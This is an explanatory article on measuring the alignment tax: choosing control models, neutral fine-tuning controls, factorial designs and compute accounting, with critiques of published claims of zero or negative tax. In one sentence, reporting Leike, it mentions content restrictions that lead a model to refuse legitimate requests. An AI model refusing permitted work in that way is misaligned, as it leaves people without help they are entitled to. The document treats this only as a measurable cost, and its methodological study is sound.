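# Measuring the alignment tax with matched baselines

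## What an alignment tax is

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by making an AI system safer or easier for people to understand, rather than building the same system without that effort. The tax may be money, computing power, time, or performance. Developers sometimes report that a safety method has no tax, or even that it improves the model. These reports compare the model with one built without the safety work, and the choice of that comparison model can determine the result.

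Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It routes its predictions partly through a layer of labelled concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", which a person can inspect and turn up or down. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) challenges the assumption that interpretability is a tax, and reports that Steerling-8B outperformed models with comparable training budgets. Its evidence is a comparison with six open models on seven benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions and a score.

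| Comparison model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score | Difference from Steerling-8B (51.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | −2.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | +10.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | +15.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | +8.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | +8.4 |

Steerling-8B's readable concepts seem to add 3.4 points when the baseline is LLaMA2 7B, but to subtract 10.2 when it is LLaDA 8B, which had roughly the same training budget as LLaMA2. The gain over LLaMA2 comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which Steerling-8B scored 44.4 and LLaMA2 13.1. Without that test, LLaMA2 is ahead by about a point. Guide Labs had given Steerling-8B an extra round of training on text rich in code and mathematics, which probably explains more of the GSM8K gap than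 the concepts do.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind Steerling-8B, compares families of models trained with and without the concept layer across a wide range of compute. The models with concepts did slightly worse, and the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. The table of six outside models could not have shown this cost, because none of them is Steerling-8B without its concepts.

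### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use of the term to a 2019 conference talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. A 2017 page by Yudkowsky, which EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists as further reading, argues that aligning a very capable AI would add significantly to its development time.

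The published version of the talk, Christiano's *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), says that people want an AI system to be competent and to try to do what they ask, which Christiano calls intent alignment. If there is a trade-off between the two, the alignment tax is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in Wiktionary. People can arrange to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or by coordinating so that nobody gains from skipping it. Researchers can also reduce it by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by finding ways to align the kinds already in use.

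Later definitions differ in scope. Wiktionary's covers only lost capability. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, adds developer time and extra compute, and gives "safety tax" as another name. The wider definition is more useful because developers can often reduce one of these by accepting more of another. For example, a model that has lost some skill may regain it with more training. In this wider sense, the alignment tax is the total of lost capability, developer time and extra compute, and the performance tax is the lost capability alone. The intervention is the change that causes the tax, whether a safety method or a readable architecture.

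### How developers make a language model

Most of the costs arise at particular stages of training, so the stages need some explanation.

Developers begin with pretraining. They run an enormous body of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model. It continues whatever text a user gives it, and it may well continue a question with more questions. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which Madsen and colleagues write for ordinary next-token models as

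L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Validation loss is the same quantity on held-out text, which the model never saw in training. A lower loss is better, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30 nats. If its loss rises by 0.1 nats, the typical probability it gives to the correct token falls by about 10%.

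Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training or using a model requires. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Large training runs need more than 10²² FLOPs.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The best-known kind for alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first write examples of good answers, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on them. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

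That last stage can go too far, since a model may learn to write odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement with the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_new(y) × log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. It measures how much the model changed, regardless of whether it improved.

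### Performance, development and time to deployment

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, divides the alignment tax into three types. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI when the company used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions better.

There is a performance tax on a capability when the aligned model performs worse at it than the unaligned model. OpenAI's first InstructGPT, for example, lost performance on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning recovered most of the loss. On other benchmarks, alignment training has raised scores, which makes the tax negative.

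An alignment tax is specific to a capability, so the same model can get worse at one task and better at another. In an OpenAI evaluation using prompts from its own users, people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though the larger model had worked examples in its prompt. By that measure the tax was heavily negative, but the tax on translation was positive. Leike adds that the preference result leaves out content restrictions, which can impose a tax of their own if the model refuses legitimate requests.

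Development taxes cover the effort and expense of aligning a model, including the RLHF code, the people who label answers, the compute, and the researchers' time. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thought most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 it was about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, his team could align a model in about three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect this to last, since future models will do work that people struggle to evaluate, and aligning them will take new methods.

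A side-by-side comparison of two models measures the performance tax but not the development tax, which includes salaries and months of work. The comparison still has to account for those development resources. If the safer model also got more compute, better data or more careful tuning, those extras may have restored whatever capability the safety work took away. The benchmark would then show a tax of zero even though the safer model took more resources to develop.

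### The formula and the missing model

For a single capability, the performance tax is a subtraction:

T = capability(control) − capability(treated)

The treated model is the one with the intervention, and the control is the one without it. A positive T is a cost and a negative T is a gain. The last column of the Steerling table is T for six different controls. Where lower numbers are better, as with validation loss, the two terms change places. (Leike prefers to convert the drop into the extra compute needed to make up for it.)

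Of the two terms, only the treated model's result is easy to get, because the developer already has that model and can test it. The control ought to be the model that the same developer would have made with the same resources but without the intervention. That model doesn't exist until somebody builds it, and at full size that can cost about as much as building the treated model did. This is presumably why the Guide Labs table contains no eight-billion-parameter Steerling without concepts.

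So researchers tend to use whatever model is at hand as the control. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general set of tests minus the score of the same model after safety training. This is the formula above with the pretrained model as the control. Using it requires no extra training, because the developer already produced it on the way to the finished product. But it represents a case where the developer stops after pretraining and spends nothing more on the model, which few companies would do.

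A reader's comment on AE Studio's *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) makes the same point in terms of money. If a lab knows a cheaper way to improve its model, spending the money on alignment is a positive tax, even if the alignment work also improves the model. Suppose a base model scores 60, safety training raises it to 62, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same budget would have raised it to 65. T is −2 when measured from the base model and +3 when measured from the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

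### Why the number matters

Developers are more likely to use a safety method if it is easy to implement and takes away little general capability. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data shapes a model's later behaviour, considers both factors. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for companies that sell access to language models in a competitive market, because their customers can easily switch. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He granted that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

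A much higher tax is tolerable where there is no competitor to lose customers to. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of the price of developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to only 11% of that price.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes how an alignment tax affects a developer's decisions. In its basic model, a developer will give up a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that add the most safety per unit of usefulness lost. A wrong value of T misranks these measures. Overestimating T keeps a good method from being used, while underestimating it lets the method displace others that would have added more safety for the same sacrifice. Redwood Research also warns that the model breaks down when the pressure for safety comes from people with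 other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators or the public. The developer's choices then depend on what those people ask for and can verify, as well as on how much usefulness is lost.

Regulators still need to know the size of the tax. Beren Millidge argues in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) that governments can and should make companies accept alignment taxes, as they do for safety in other industries. An agency that read only the LLaMA2 row of the Steerling table could conclude that readable models carry no tax, and require them by law without allowing for one. If the LLaDA row is closer to the truth, every company under that law would have an unplanned ten-point handicap and a strong reason to comply only on paper. Overestimating the tax does damage too. According to AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, some policymakers and investors already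 associate "safety" with compliance overhead and lost market share.

### Two opposed expectations

Many people expect safety to always reduce performance. LessWrong's entry describes a best case, "No Tax", in which alignment takes away no performance, and a worst case, "Max Tax", in which it takes away all of it. On this view, the actual tax lies somewhere in between and is never negative, because a safety requirement rules out some of the systems a developer could have built. A developer without the requirement can build any of the remaining systems as well as the excluded ones, so the best unrestricted system is at least as capable as the best restricted one.

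AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, expects a negative tax. Its essay argues that some alignment methods may improve a model so much that even a developer with no interest in safety would have to adopt them, and it lists several techniques as examples. The company had also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and most rejected the statement that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. As a commenter pointed out, this is a weak test, because anyone who sees even a slight overlap between the two would reject the statement.

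Millidge reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that capability has many dimensions, and that limiting some of them can be what makes a system worth paying for. Base models, for example, can produce a far wider range of text than models after RLHF, but are close to useless for most commercial work.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models go wrong, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that usefulness must suffer. The two camps would still disagree about the baseline. Those who argue that the tax cannot be negative compare the safe system with the best system anyone could have built without the safety requirement, while Millidge compares it with the base model that came before it. A method that performs worse than the first baseline can still outperform the second.

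## Choosing the model to compare against

A safety method's performance tax depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with the model. Researchers can choose between four kinds of control. The table lists them with invented scores, for a model that scores 56 on a capability test after safety fine-tuning. Safety fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

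| Control | Question | Control's score (invented) | Performance tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before the intervention | What changed? | 60 | 4 |
| The same model after neutral fine-tuning | What did the safety content cause? | 57 | 1 |
| The best model the same budget could have bought | What did the developer give up? | 63 | 7 |
| The same model after a rival safety method | Which method is cheaper? | 55 | −1 |

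The before-and-after comparison gives a tax of 4 points, but any further training can damage skills a model already has. Researchers measure that damage with neutral fine-tuning, in which they train another copy of the starting model on data that resembles the safety data in amount, source and format but has no safety content. In the example, this copy drops to 57, so 3 of the 4 points come from fine-tuning in general and 1 comes from the safety content.

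Both figures are useful. A company that would have released the model as it stood loses 4 points by making it safer, while one that was going to fine-tune it anyway, perhaps to teach it a house style, loses about 1. Anyone trying to improve the method also needs the breakdown, because rewriting the safety examples could recover the 1 point, but recovering the other 3 requires a gentler way of training.

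The best model for the same budget is the hardest control to build, because nobody knows what that model is. Researchers instead train a few strong alternatives and keep the best one. The resulting tax is a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better use for the money. It also depends on what the developer would otherwise have spent the money on. If the alternative was to buy more programming data, the safety work may have a large tax on coding and none on translation.

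A rival method is the natural control for a developer who has already decided to make the model safer. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a way to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on their own refusals. A rival method, SafePath, had a much smaller training set, so the researchers retrained it on the same prompts they used for ThinkSafe. SafePath's average rate of harmful answers was still 11.5%, against 4.5% for ThinkSafe, so the amount of data does not explain the gap. A method that barely changes the model will usually appear to lose little capability, so to find out which method has the lower alignment tax, a developer would also have to compare capability at the same level of safety.

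Methods with the same purpose can have opposite side effects. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, applied two privacy defences to Llama-3.2-1B. NPO made the model 35% more likely to go along with harmful instructions, while RMU made it 8% less likely. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, NPO instead reduced that likelihood by 12%. So a tax measured for one method on one model may not apply to another method, or even to the same method on another model.

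### How to build a neutral control

If the safety data consists of 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by a language model, the neutral data should be 10,000 harmless requests of similar length, with answers written by the same language model in the same layout. The researchers train both copies for the same number of steps and tokens, with the same learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the model's parameters. Any other difference between the two training runs could also explain the result.

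Matching the number of examples is not enough, because examples can differ in length. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They used two sets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, and cut Alpaca down so that both had 14,624 pairs, but Dolly still contained more tokens. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, which suggests Dolly had roughly twice as much text. They also point out that training for the same number of passes on datasets of different sizes gives one model more steps than the other.

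The format of the answers can matter even more. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small models on several harmless tasks, two of which had answers of a single letter or a yes or no. Some of the resulting models then gave single-character answers to questions about dangerous topics. Llama Guard, the automatic judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. A neutral control trained on yes-or-no questions would have the same problem, so it would look less safe than it is, and the safety-trained model would look better by comparison.

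The length and layout of the training text are easy to overlook. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tested how fine-tuning models on worked reasoning, averaging 2,408 tokens per answer, affected safety. Its control used MetaMathQA, a set of maths problems. The paper acknowledges that this control changed both the source of the text and the tags used to mark reasoning, and did not isolate answer length or mathematical content. Any of these could explain a difference between the two models.

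The same researchers searched their 10,000 training examples for dangerous keywords and flagged 146, nearly all because they mentioned the poison ricin in a chemistry or science problem. A neutral dataset needs a check like this because if it contains even a few hundred refusals, the control has had some safety training and the measured tax will be too small.

When a safety method removes training data, the neutral control removes the same amount at random. *DataShield* (2026) removes examples that are likely to make a model less safe, or masks the risky parts of answers so that the model does not learn from them. Its controls delete random examples or mask random passages, up to the same limit. Without these controls, a benefit from choosing the right examples would look the same as a benefit from training on less data.

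### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues also wanted to know whether the loss of safety came from the new material or from the process of fine-tuning. They kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but had the starting model, Llama-3.2-1B, write the answers, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. The rest of the procedure was the same, including shortcuts that reduced the computing resources needed for training, such as storing the model's parameters at lower precision. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

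Models trained on their own answers complied with far fewer of these requests than models trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, one pass through the data made the model slightly safer than before, but further passes left it slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues concluded that most of the damage came from the content or format of the new answers.

They measured safety, but the same design would work for capability. A model has little to learn from answers it would already have given, so if training on them reduces its skill, the training process is probably the cause. Suppose that in the invented example a copy trained on such answers had scored 59. The 4 points would then divide into 1 for the process, 2 for learning new material of any kind, and 1 for the safety content. This control can't replace neutral fine-tuning, because safety training teaches the model something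 new and a fair control should also learn something new.

### A published neutral control

Meng and colleagues ran neutral fine-tuning for four cases in which a defence against one risk had made another worse. They trained each starting model on GSM8K maths problems, with the same update budget as the defence. The outcomes are risks, so a positive number means the model got worse.

| Model and defence | Risk measured | Change after defence | Change after neutral fine-tuning |
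|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO (privacy) | Complying with harmful instructions | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias (fairness) | Privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Task Vector (fairness) | Complying with harmful instructions | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Maths training alone raised the risk by 19.9%, about a third of the 56.3% rise with the Task Vector defence. A before-and-after comparison would have counted the whole rise as an effect of the defence. For NPO, the before-and-after figure was, if anything, too low, because neutral training made that model slightly safer.

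The control is rough. Maths problems differ from privacy and fairness data in subject and layout, and NPO trains a model to forget text, while the control was trained to imitate it. Meng and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out every general effect of updating a model. They also picked cases where the defence had done harm, which favours large effects. Even so, in all four cases the defence raised the risk by at least 25 percentage points more than the maths training did. To overturn the result, a better-matched control would have to raise the risk much more than the maths training did.

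### Interventions that change several things at once

Refusals tend to be short. If the neutral answers are long, the comparison mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of answer length. If the researchers shorten the neutral answers, the control may learn to be terse. A two-by-two design separates these effects by training four models, one for each combination of content and format. The scores here are again invented, and the starting model scores 60.

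| | Short answers | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral content | 50 | 58 |
| Safety content | 48 | 57 |

Reading down a column gives the effect of the safety content, which is 2 points with short answers and 1 point with reasoning. Reading along a row gives the effect of short answers, which is 8 points with neutral content and 9 with safety content. The difference between those last two is the interaction:

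interaction = (57 − 48) − (58 − 50) = 1

Short answers do slightly more damage when they are also refusals. A researcher who trained only two models, one on short refusals and one on neutral answers with reasoning, would find a 10-point gap and could easily attribute all of it to safety.

Published comparisons often fill only part of the table. *Safety Tax* (2025) fills only the bottom row. Reasoning accuracy fell by 30.91% after training on short refusals and by 7.09% after training on safety answers that included reasoning. Without the top row, we can't tell whether short harmless answers would have reduced accuracy as much as short refusals did.

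The design also suits interpretable models. Steerling-8B had both a concept layer and an extra round of training on text rich in code and maths. Training four models, one for each combination of having or lacking these two features, would show how much of its maths score came from the concept layer. The drawback is that each added change doubles the number of models, so three changes need eight and four need sixteen. A team that can train only two models should make them differ only in the safety change.

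### AE Studio's ten examples

AE Studio lists ten pieces of research as evidence that techniques often described as safety measures also improve performance. To establish a negative tax, a study must show that the intervention made the model safer and that the model then outperformed a control that had everything except the safety component. The right-hand column below gives the evidence missing from AE Studio's summaries.

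| Technique | Difficulty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A small model corrects a larger model's answers | Second model, extra inference, teacher-written data | The same corrector, trained on corrections that ignore safety |
| A critic model comments on other models' answers | Second model | The answering model revising its own work at the same cost |
| A model checks its own reasoning steps | Extra inference | The same model spending as much computation on more attempts |
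| Training for several human preferences at once | The results are alignment scores | Capability tests, with a model trained for helpfulness alone |
| Averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF | Reduces an existing tax | The same averaging after training with no safety content |
| Rewarding accurate answers drawn from retrieved documents | Capability method relabelled | Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data |
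| Training on critiques of wrong solutions | Capability method relabelled, possibly with a stronger teacher | Correct solutions by the same writer, and a safety test |
| Feedback on each step of a maths solution | Capability method relabelled | As much feedback on final answers alone, and a safety test |
| Steering a model through its internal activations | The rivals are other steering methods | General capability, with and without steering |
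| Generating and recombining candidate answers | Capability method relabelled | A safety test |

Inference here means running a finished model to get an answer. A model that uses more computation on each question will often do better, for reasons unrelated to safety.

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to rewrite another model's answers, and they ran one of the controls themselves. The seven-billion-parameter version made GPT-4's answers 17.5% more helpful and 26.9% more harmless by their measures. For the control, they had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers, which raised helpfulness by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%. Aligner therefore improved GPT-4's harmlessness more than self-revision did, but improved its helpfulness less.

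With a weaker model, Alpaca2-7B, Aligner did better than self-criticism on both helpfulness (36.6% against 30.1%) and harmlessness (58.9% against 14.4%). But GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and human annotators wrote the corrections that Aligner learned from, so a weak model that uses Aligner benefits indirectly from much stronger writers. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the extra model adds computation to every answer. That may well be worthwhile, but a developer could also train a corrector to improve answers without regard to safety, and that corrector is the control for a claim that the alignment tax is negative.

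The critic model is Shepherd, which has seven billion parameters. AE Studio writes that GPT-4 and human judges significantly preferred its critiques to those of much larger models. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the model against only one rival of a different size, ChatGPT. GPT-4 preferred Shepherd's critiques to ChatGPT's 56% of the time, and human judges did so 49.6% of the time, which is a tie. The judges rated only the critiques, but a negative tax depends on whether the criticised model then gave better answers.

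Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2025), in *Zero-Shot Verification-guided Chain of Thoughts*, had a model verify its own reasoning step by step, with no extra training. According to AE Studio, this improved accuracy on maths and commonsense questions. But checking takes computation, which the model could instead use to solve each problem several times and choose the most common answer. If checking beats that, it is a good use of computation, but it would still be unclear what had become safer.

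*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee et al., 2024) presents the method for balancing several preferences. The method produces a range of models that strike different balances between goals such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and it did better on those goals than competing methods. That makes it a way to reach several alignment goals with a smaller alignment tax, but a comparison between alignment methods doesn't show whether a developer should do alignment at all. Weight averaging has a similar limit, because AE Studio itself describes the benefit as alignment with minimal loss of earlier knowledge, which is a smaller tax and not a negative one.

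The remaining methods help models answer more questions correctly. Of these, training on critiques of wrong solutions has the best evidence. AE Studio reports that it beat ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions and, with about 50,000 examples, matched models trained with far more data and 140 times as much compute. The search method in the last row also held inference compute fixed, so extra computation does not explain its gains. These are good reasons to use both methods. But Christiano distinguished an AI system's competence from whether it is trying to do what people ask, and solving more maths or planning problems is competence. Counting every method that makes a model more accurate as alignment would make the alignment tax negative by definition.

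### The argument over negative taxes

AE Studio grants that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax, and concludes only that the evidence is now strong enough to undermine the blanket assumption that safety is a drain. Its main example is RLHF. The company argues that competing labs all adopted RLHF because models trained with it were better products, and it quotes a 2022 claim by Anthropic that alignment training made large models more capable. An earlier essay from the company made the same point about GPT-4, which is both safer and far more useful than its base model.

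Several people who commented on that essay objected to the comparison. One pointed out that turning the base model into GPT-4 involved two kinds of training. The model learned to answer questions, which made it more useful and also more dangerous. It also learned to refuse dangerous questions, and this safety training made it safer and slightly less useful. Both kinds together can make a model much more useful even if the safety training alone makes it less useful.

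Another commenter proposed training a model on ratings from people told to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, which would amount to a neutral control for RLHF. The commenter doubted that this model would be any less capable and thought it would probably be more capable. They also gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. This habit makes the agent more capable overall, but checking whether the action is ethical as well as whether it will work takes a little longer, so the ethical check has a small positive alignment tax.

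AE Studio accepted that calling a whole technique tax-free may be too simple when a small change could make it serve other purposes. It maintained its narrower claim that a method invented for safety might prove too useful for any company to ignore. In reply to the objection that a lab might know a more efficient way to get the same gain, it said that some alignment techniques might themselves be the most efficient way to improve certain capabilities.

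That is a claim about the best model the same budget could have bought, and it could be true. The commenters' main objection concerns the neutral control. RLHF could pass one of these tests and fail the other. It might be the best thing a lab could do with a base model, and yet a version that ignored harmlessness might do slightly better. The wide adoption of RLHF is good evidence that the whole package is worth having, but weak evidence about the safety part, because companies adopted that part together with the rest.

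Another objection was about what finding a negative tax would mean. A commenter wrote, and AE Studio agreed, that alignment research could make AI systems more useful on average while a safe version of a very powerful AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

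## Matching compute, parameters and data

After choosing a control, researchers need a resource account, which lists all the resources the developer used to make the treated model and the control, side by side and in the same units.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, one formula gives the largest entry in the account:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOPs, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2P FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 4P more. Inference needs only the first step, so it takes about 2P FLOPs per token.

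The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it. The cost of attention grows with the context length, which is the number of tokens the model reads at once:

C_attention ≈ 6 × layers × width × context length × D

Width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. Some engineers write 12 instead of 6 because they also count comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not use.

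In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, that is 2.26 × 10²² FLOPs per model. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 2,048 tokens, attention adds about 4%. With a context of 16,384 tokens it would add 31%, so two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens can differ in compute by about a quarter.

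O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs of compute, or 8.32 × P × D. This exceeds 6 × P × D mainly because their software saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Adding attention and one repeated forward pass to the formula gives about 8.3 × P × D, which agrees well with the measurement. Researchers can count compute either way if they use the same method for both models. Using the measured figure for the treated model and 6 × P × D for the control would produce a false 39% difference in compute.

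### What the estimate leaves out

Safety training can use a lot of compute outside the final training run. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 safe answers of 500 tokens each. To get them, the developer had the model write ten answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model of the same size scored highest.

| Entry | Working | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the chosen answers | 6 × 7 billion × 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
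| Writing all ten answers to each prompt | 2 × 7 billion × 500 million | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Scoring them with the reward model | 2 × 7 billion × 500 million | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Total | | 16.1 × 10¹⁸ |

A control trained on 100,000 ready-made answers would match the treated model in tokens but use only about an eighth of the compute. A fairer control would also keep the best of ten answers, chosen by a reward model that does not score safety.

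The account should also include the training of the reward model, any labels that another model produced, failed runs, and human feedback, measured in both hours and money. If a larger model generated the training text, generating it can easily take more compute than training on it. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 billion FLOPs to generate a token, while a 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 41 billion to train on it. The compute that originally trained the larger model is harder to assign, since many projects may share it. Researchers can leave it out if the control learns from the same teacher.

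Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) cover some of these entries, to help developers work out whether a model exceeds the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and uses the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It lets developers leave out reward models, the training of teacher models, failed experiments and repeated calculations that save memory. These exclusions are reasonable for a legal threshold, which is meant to reflect how much compute went into a model's capabilities. But an alignment tax is about what the developer gave up, so the total has to include reward models and failed experiments.

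O'Brien and colleagues reported the compute used by their intervention in unusual detail. The intervention is a filter that removes text about dangerous biology from the data before training. The most thorough version took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the compute for training a model. Running the filter over the training data used less than a third of this. Most of the rest went to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, which wrote and labeled examples for the filter to learn from.

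The overhead of filtering looks quite different when measured in hours. The filtering run occupied 80 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train these models, for about a day and a half. This comes to 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 it took to train a model. The GPUs were probably idle for much of the time, because the first stage of the filter is a keyword search that runs on ordinary processors. But a company that rents GPUs by the hour would still pay for that idle time.

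### When the intervention adds parts to the model

Measures of efficiency often disagree in this way. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) showed that parameters, FLOPs and speed can rank the same models in different orders. It compared versions of an image model that cut each picture into patches of different sizes. The version with the smallest patches had slightly fewer parameters than the one with the largest (86.5 million against 95.3 million), but it needed 84 times as many FLOPs per picture and took 65 times as long.

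Matching compute, parameters and data becomes a practical problem when a method adds a module to the model, such as Steerling-8B's concept layer. For example, a hypothetical control model has 1 billion parameters and is trained on 20 billion tokens. The intervention adds a module of 0.2 billion parameters that processes every token twice, so the module uses as much compute as 0.4 billion ordinary parameters.

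| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training FLOPs | Inference FLOPs per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.0 | 20 | 1.20 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 |
| Control plus module | 1.2 | 20 | 1.68 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 |
| Control plus module, trained on less text | 1.2 | 14.3 | 1.20 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 |
| Main network shrunk to equalise parameters | 1.0 | 20 | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 |
| Main network shrunk to equalise inference | 0.8 | 20 | 1.20 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 |

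No treated model here can match the control in all four columns. With the same number of parameters as the control, a treated model needs more compute per token, so matching compute per token means giving it fewer parameters. A module that used each parameter exactly once per token would allow all four columns to match, but the treated model would still have a smaller main network.

The right match depends on the claim. A developer who claims that a safety module can be added to an existing design without reducing performance should keep the main network and the training text the same, and report the extra compute. A developer who claims that the safer model is as good for the same training compute has to equalise that compute, including what was used outside the final run. Matching parameters suits a claim about memory, such as whether the model fits on a phone. Matching training tokens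 matters most where text is scarce.

Companies with many users may care more about inference. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80–90% of machine-learning work. For them, a module that adds 40% to the compute needed for every answer, as in the second row, could be a serious tax even if benchmark scores are identical.

Matching compute can also produce a bad control. Dehghani and colleagues describe a comparison in which researchers shrank BERT, an older language model, until it used as little compute as their new design. The shrunken BERT had 20 million parameters in 6 layers, while the new design had 425 million in 40 layers. A model as small as that BERT was likely to perform worse regardless of the new design's merits. They recommend trying several matches when no single one is fair, and reporting every measure of resource use.

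### Adding, replacing and repeating data

Suppose the control trains on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text and the intervention is 1 billion tokens of safety documents. If the safety documents are added to the ordinary text, the treated model gets 1% more training than the control. If they replace some of it, the treated model sees 1% less ordinary text. Replacement is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. Isolating the effect of the safety content requires a control with 1 billion tokens of neutral documents in the same place, as in neutral fine-tuning.

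When an intervention removes text from the training data, researchers can replace it with new text or repeat some of what remains. Repetition keeps the number of tokens equal, but a model usually learns less from text it has already seen. The neutral control, which is trained with the same amount of text removed at random, should therefore have as much repetition in its training data as the treated model.

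Datasets with the same number of tokens can also differ in quality. If the safety documents are better written than the web pages they replace, capability may rise for that reason alone. Capability may fall if the original text was already well suited to the benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* used DCLM, a collection of web text whose creators had tuned it on several of the benchmarks in the study, so mixing in almost any other text might lower scores on them.

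Training text can also overlap with the tests. If added documents contain the test questions, or many similar ones, the score will rise without any general gain in skill. Filtering can lower the score without any general loss of skill if it removes text that would have given the model practice with the test's format.

### Removing hazardous biology

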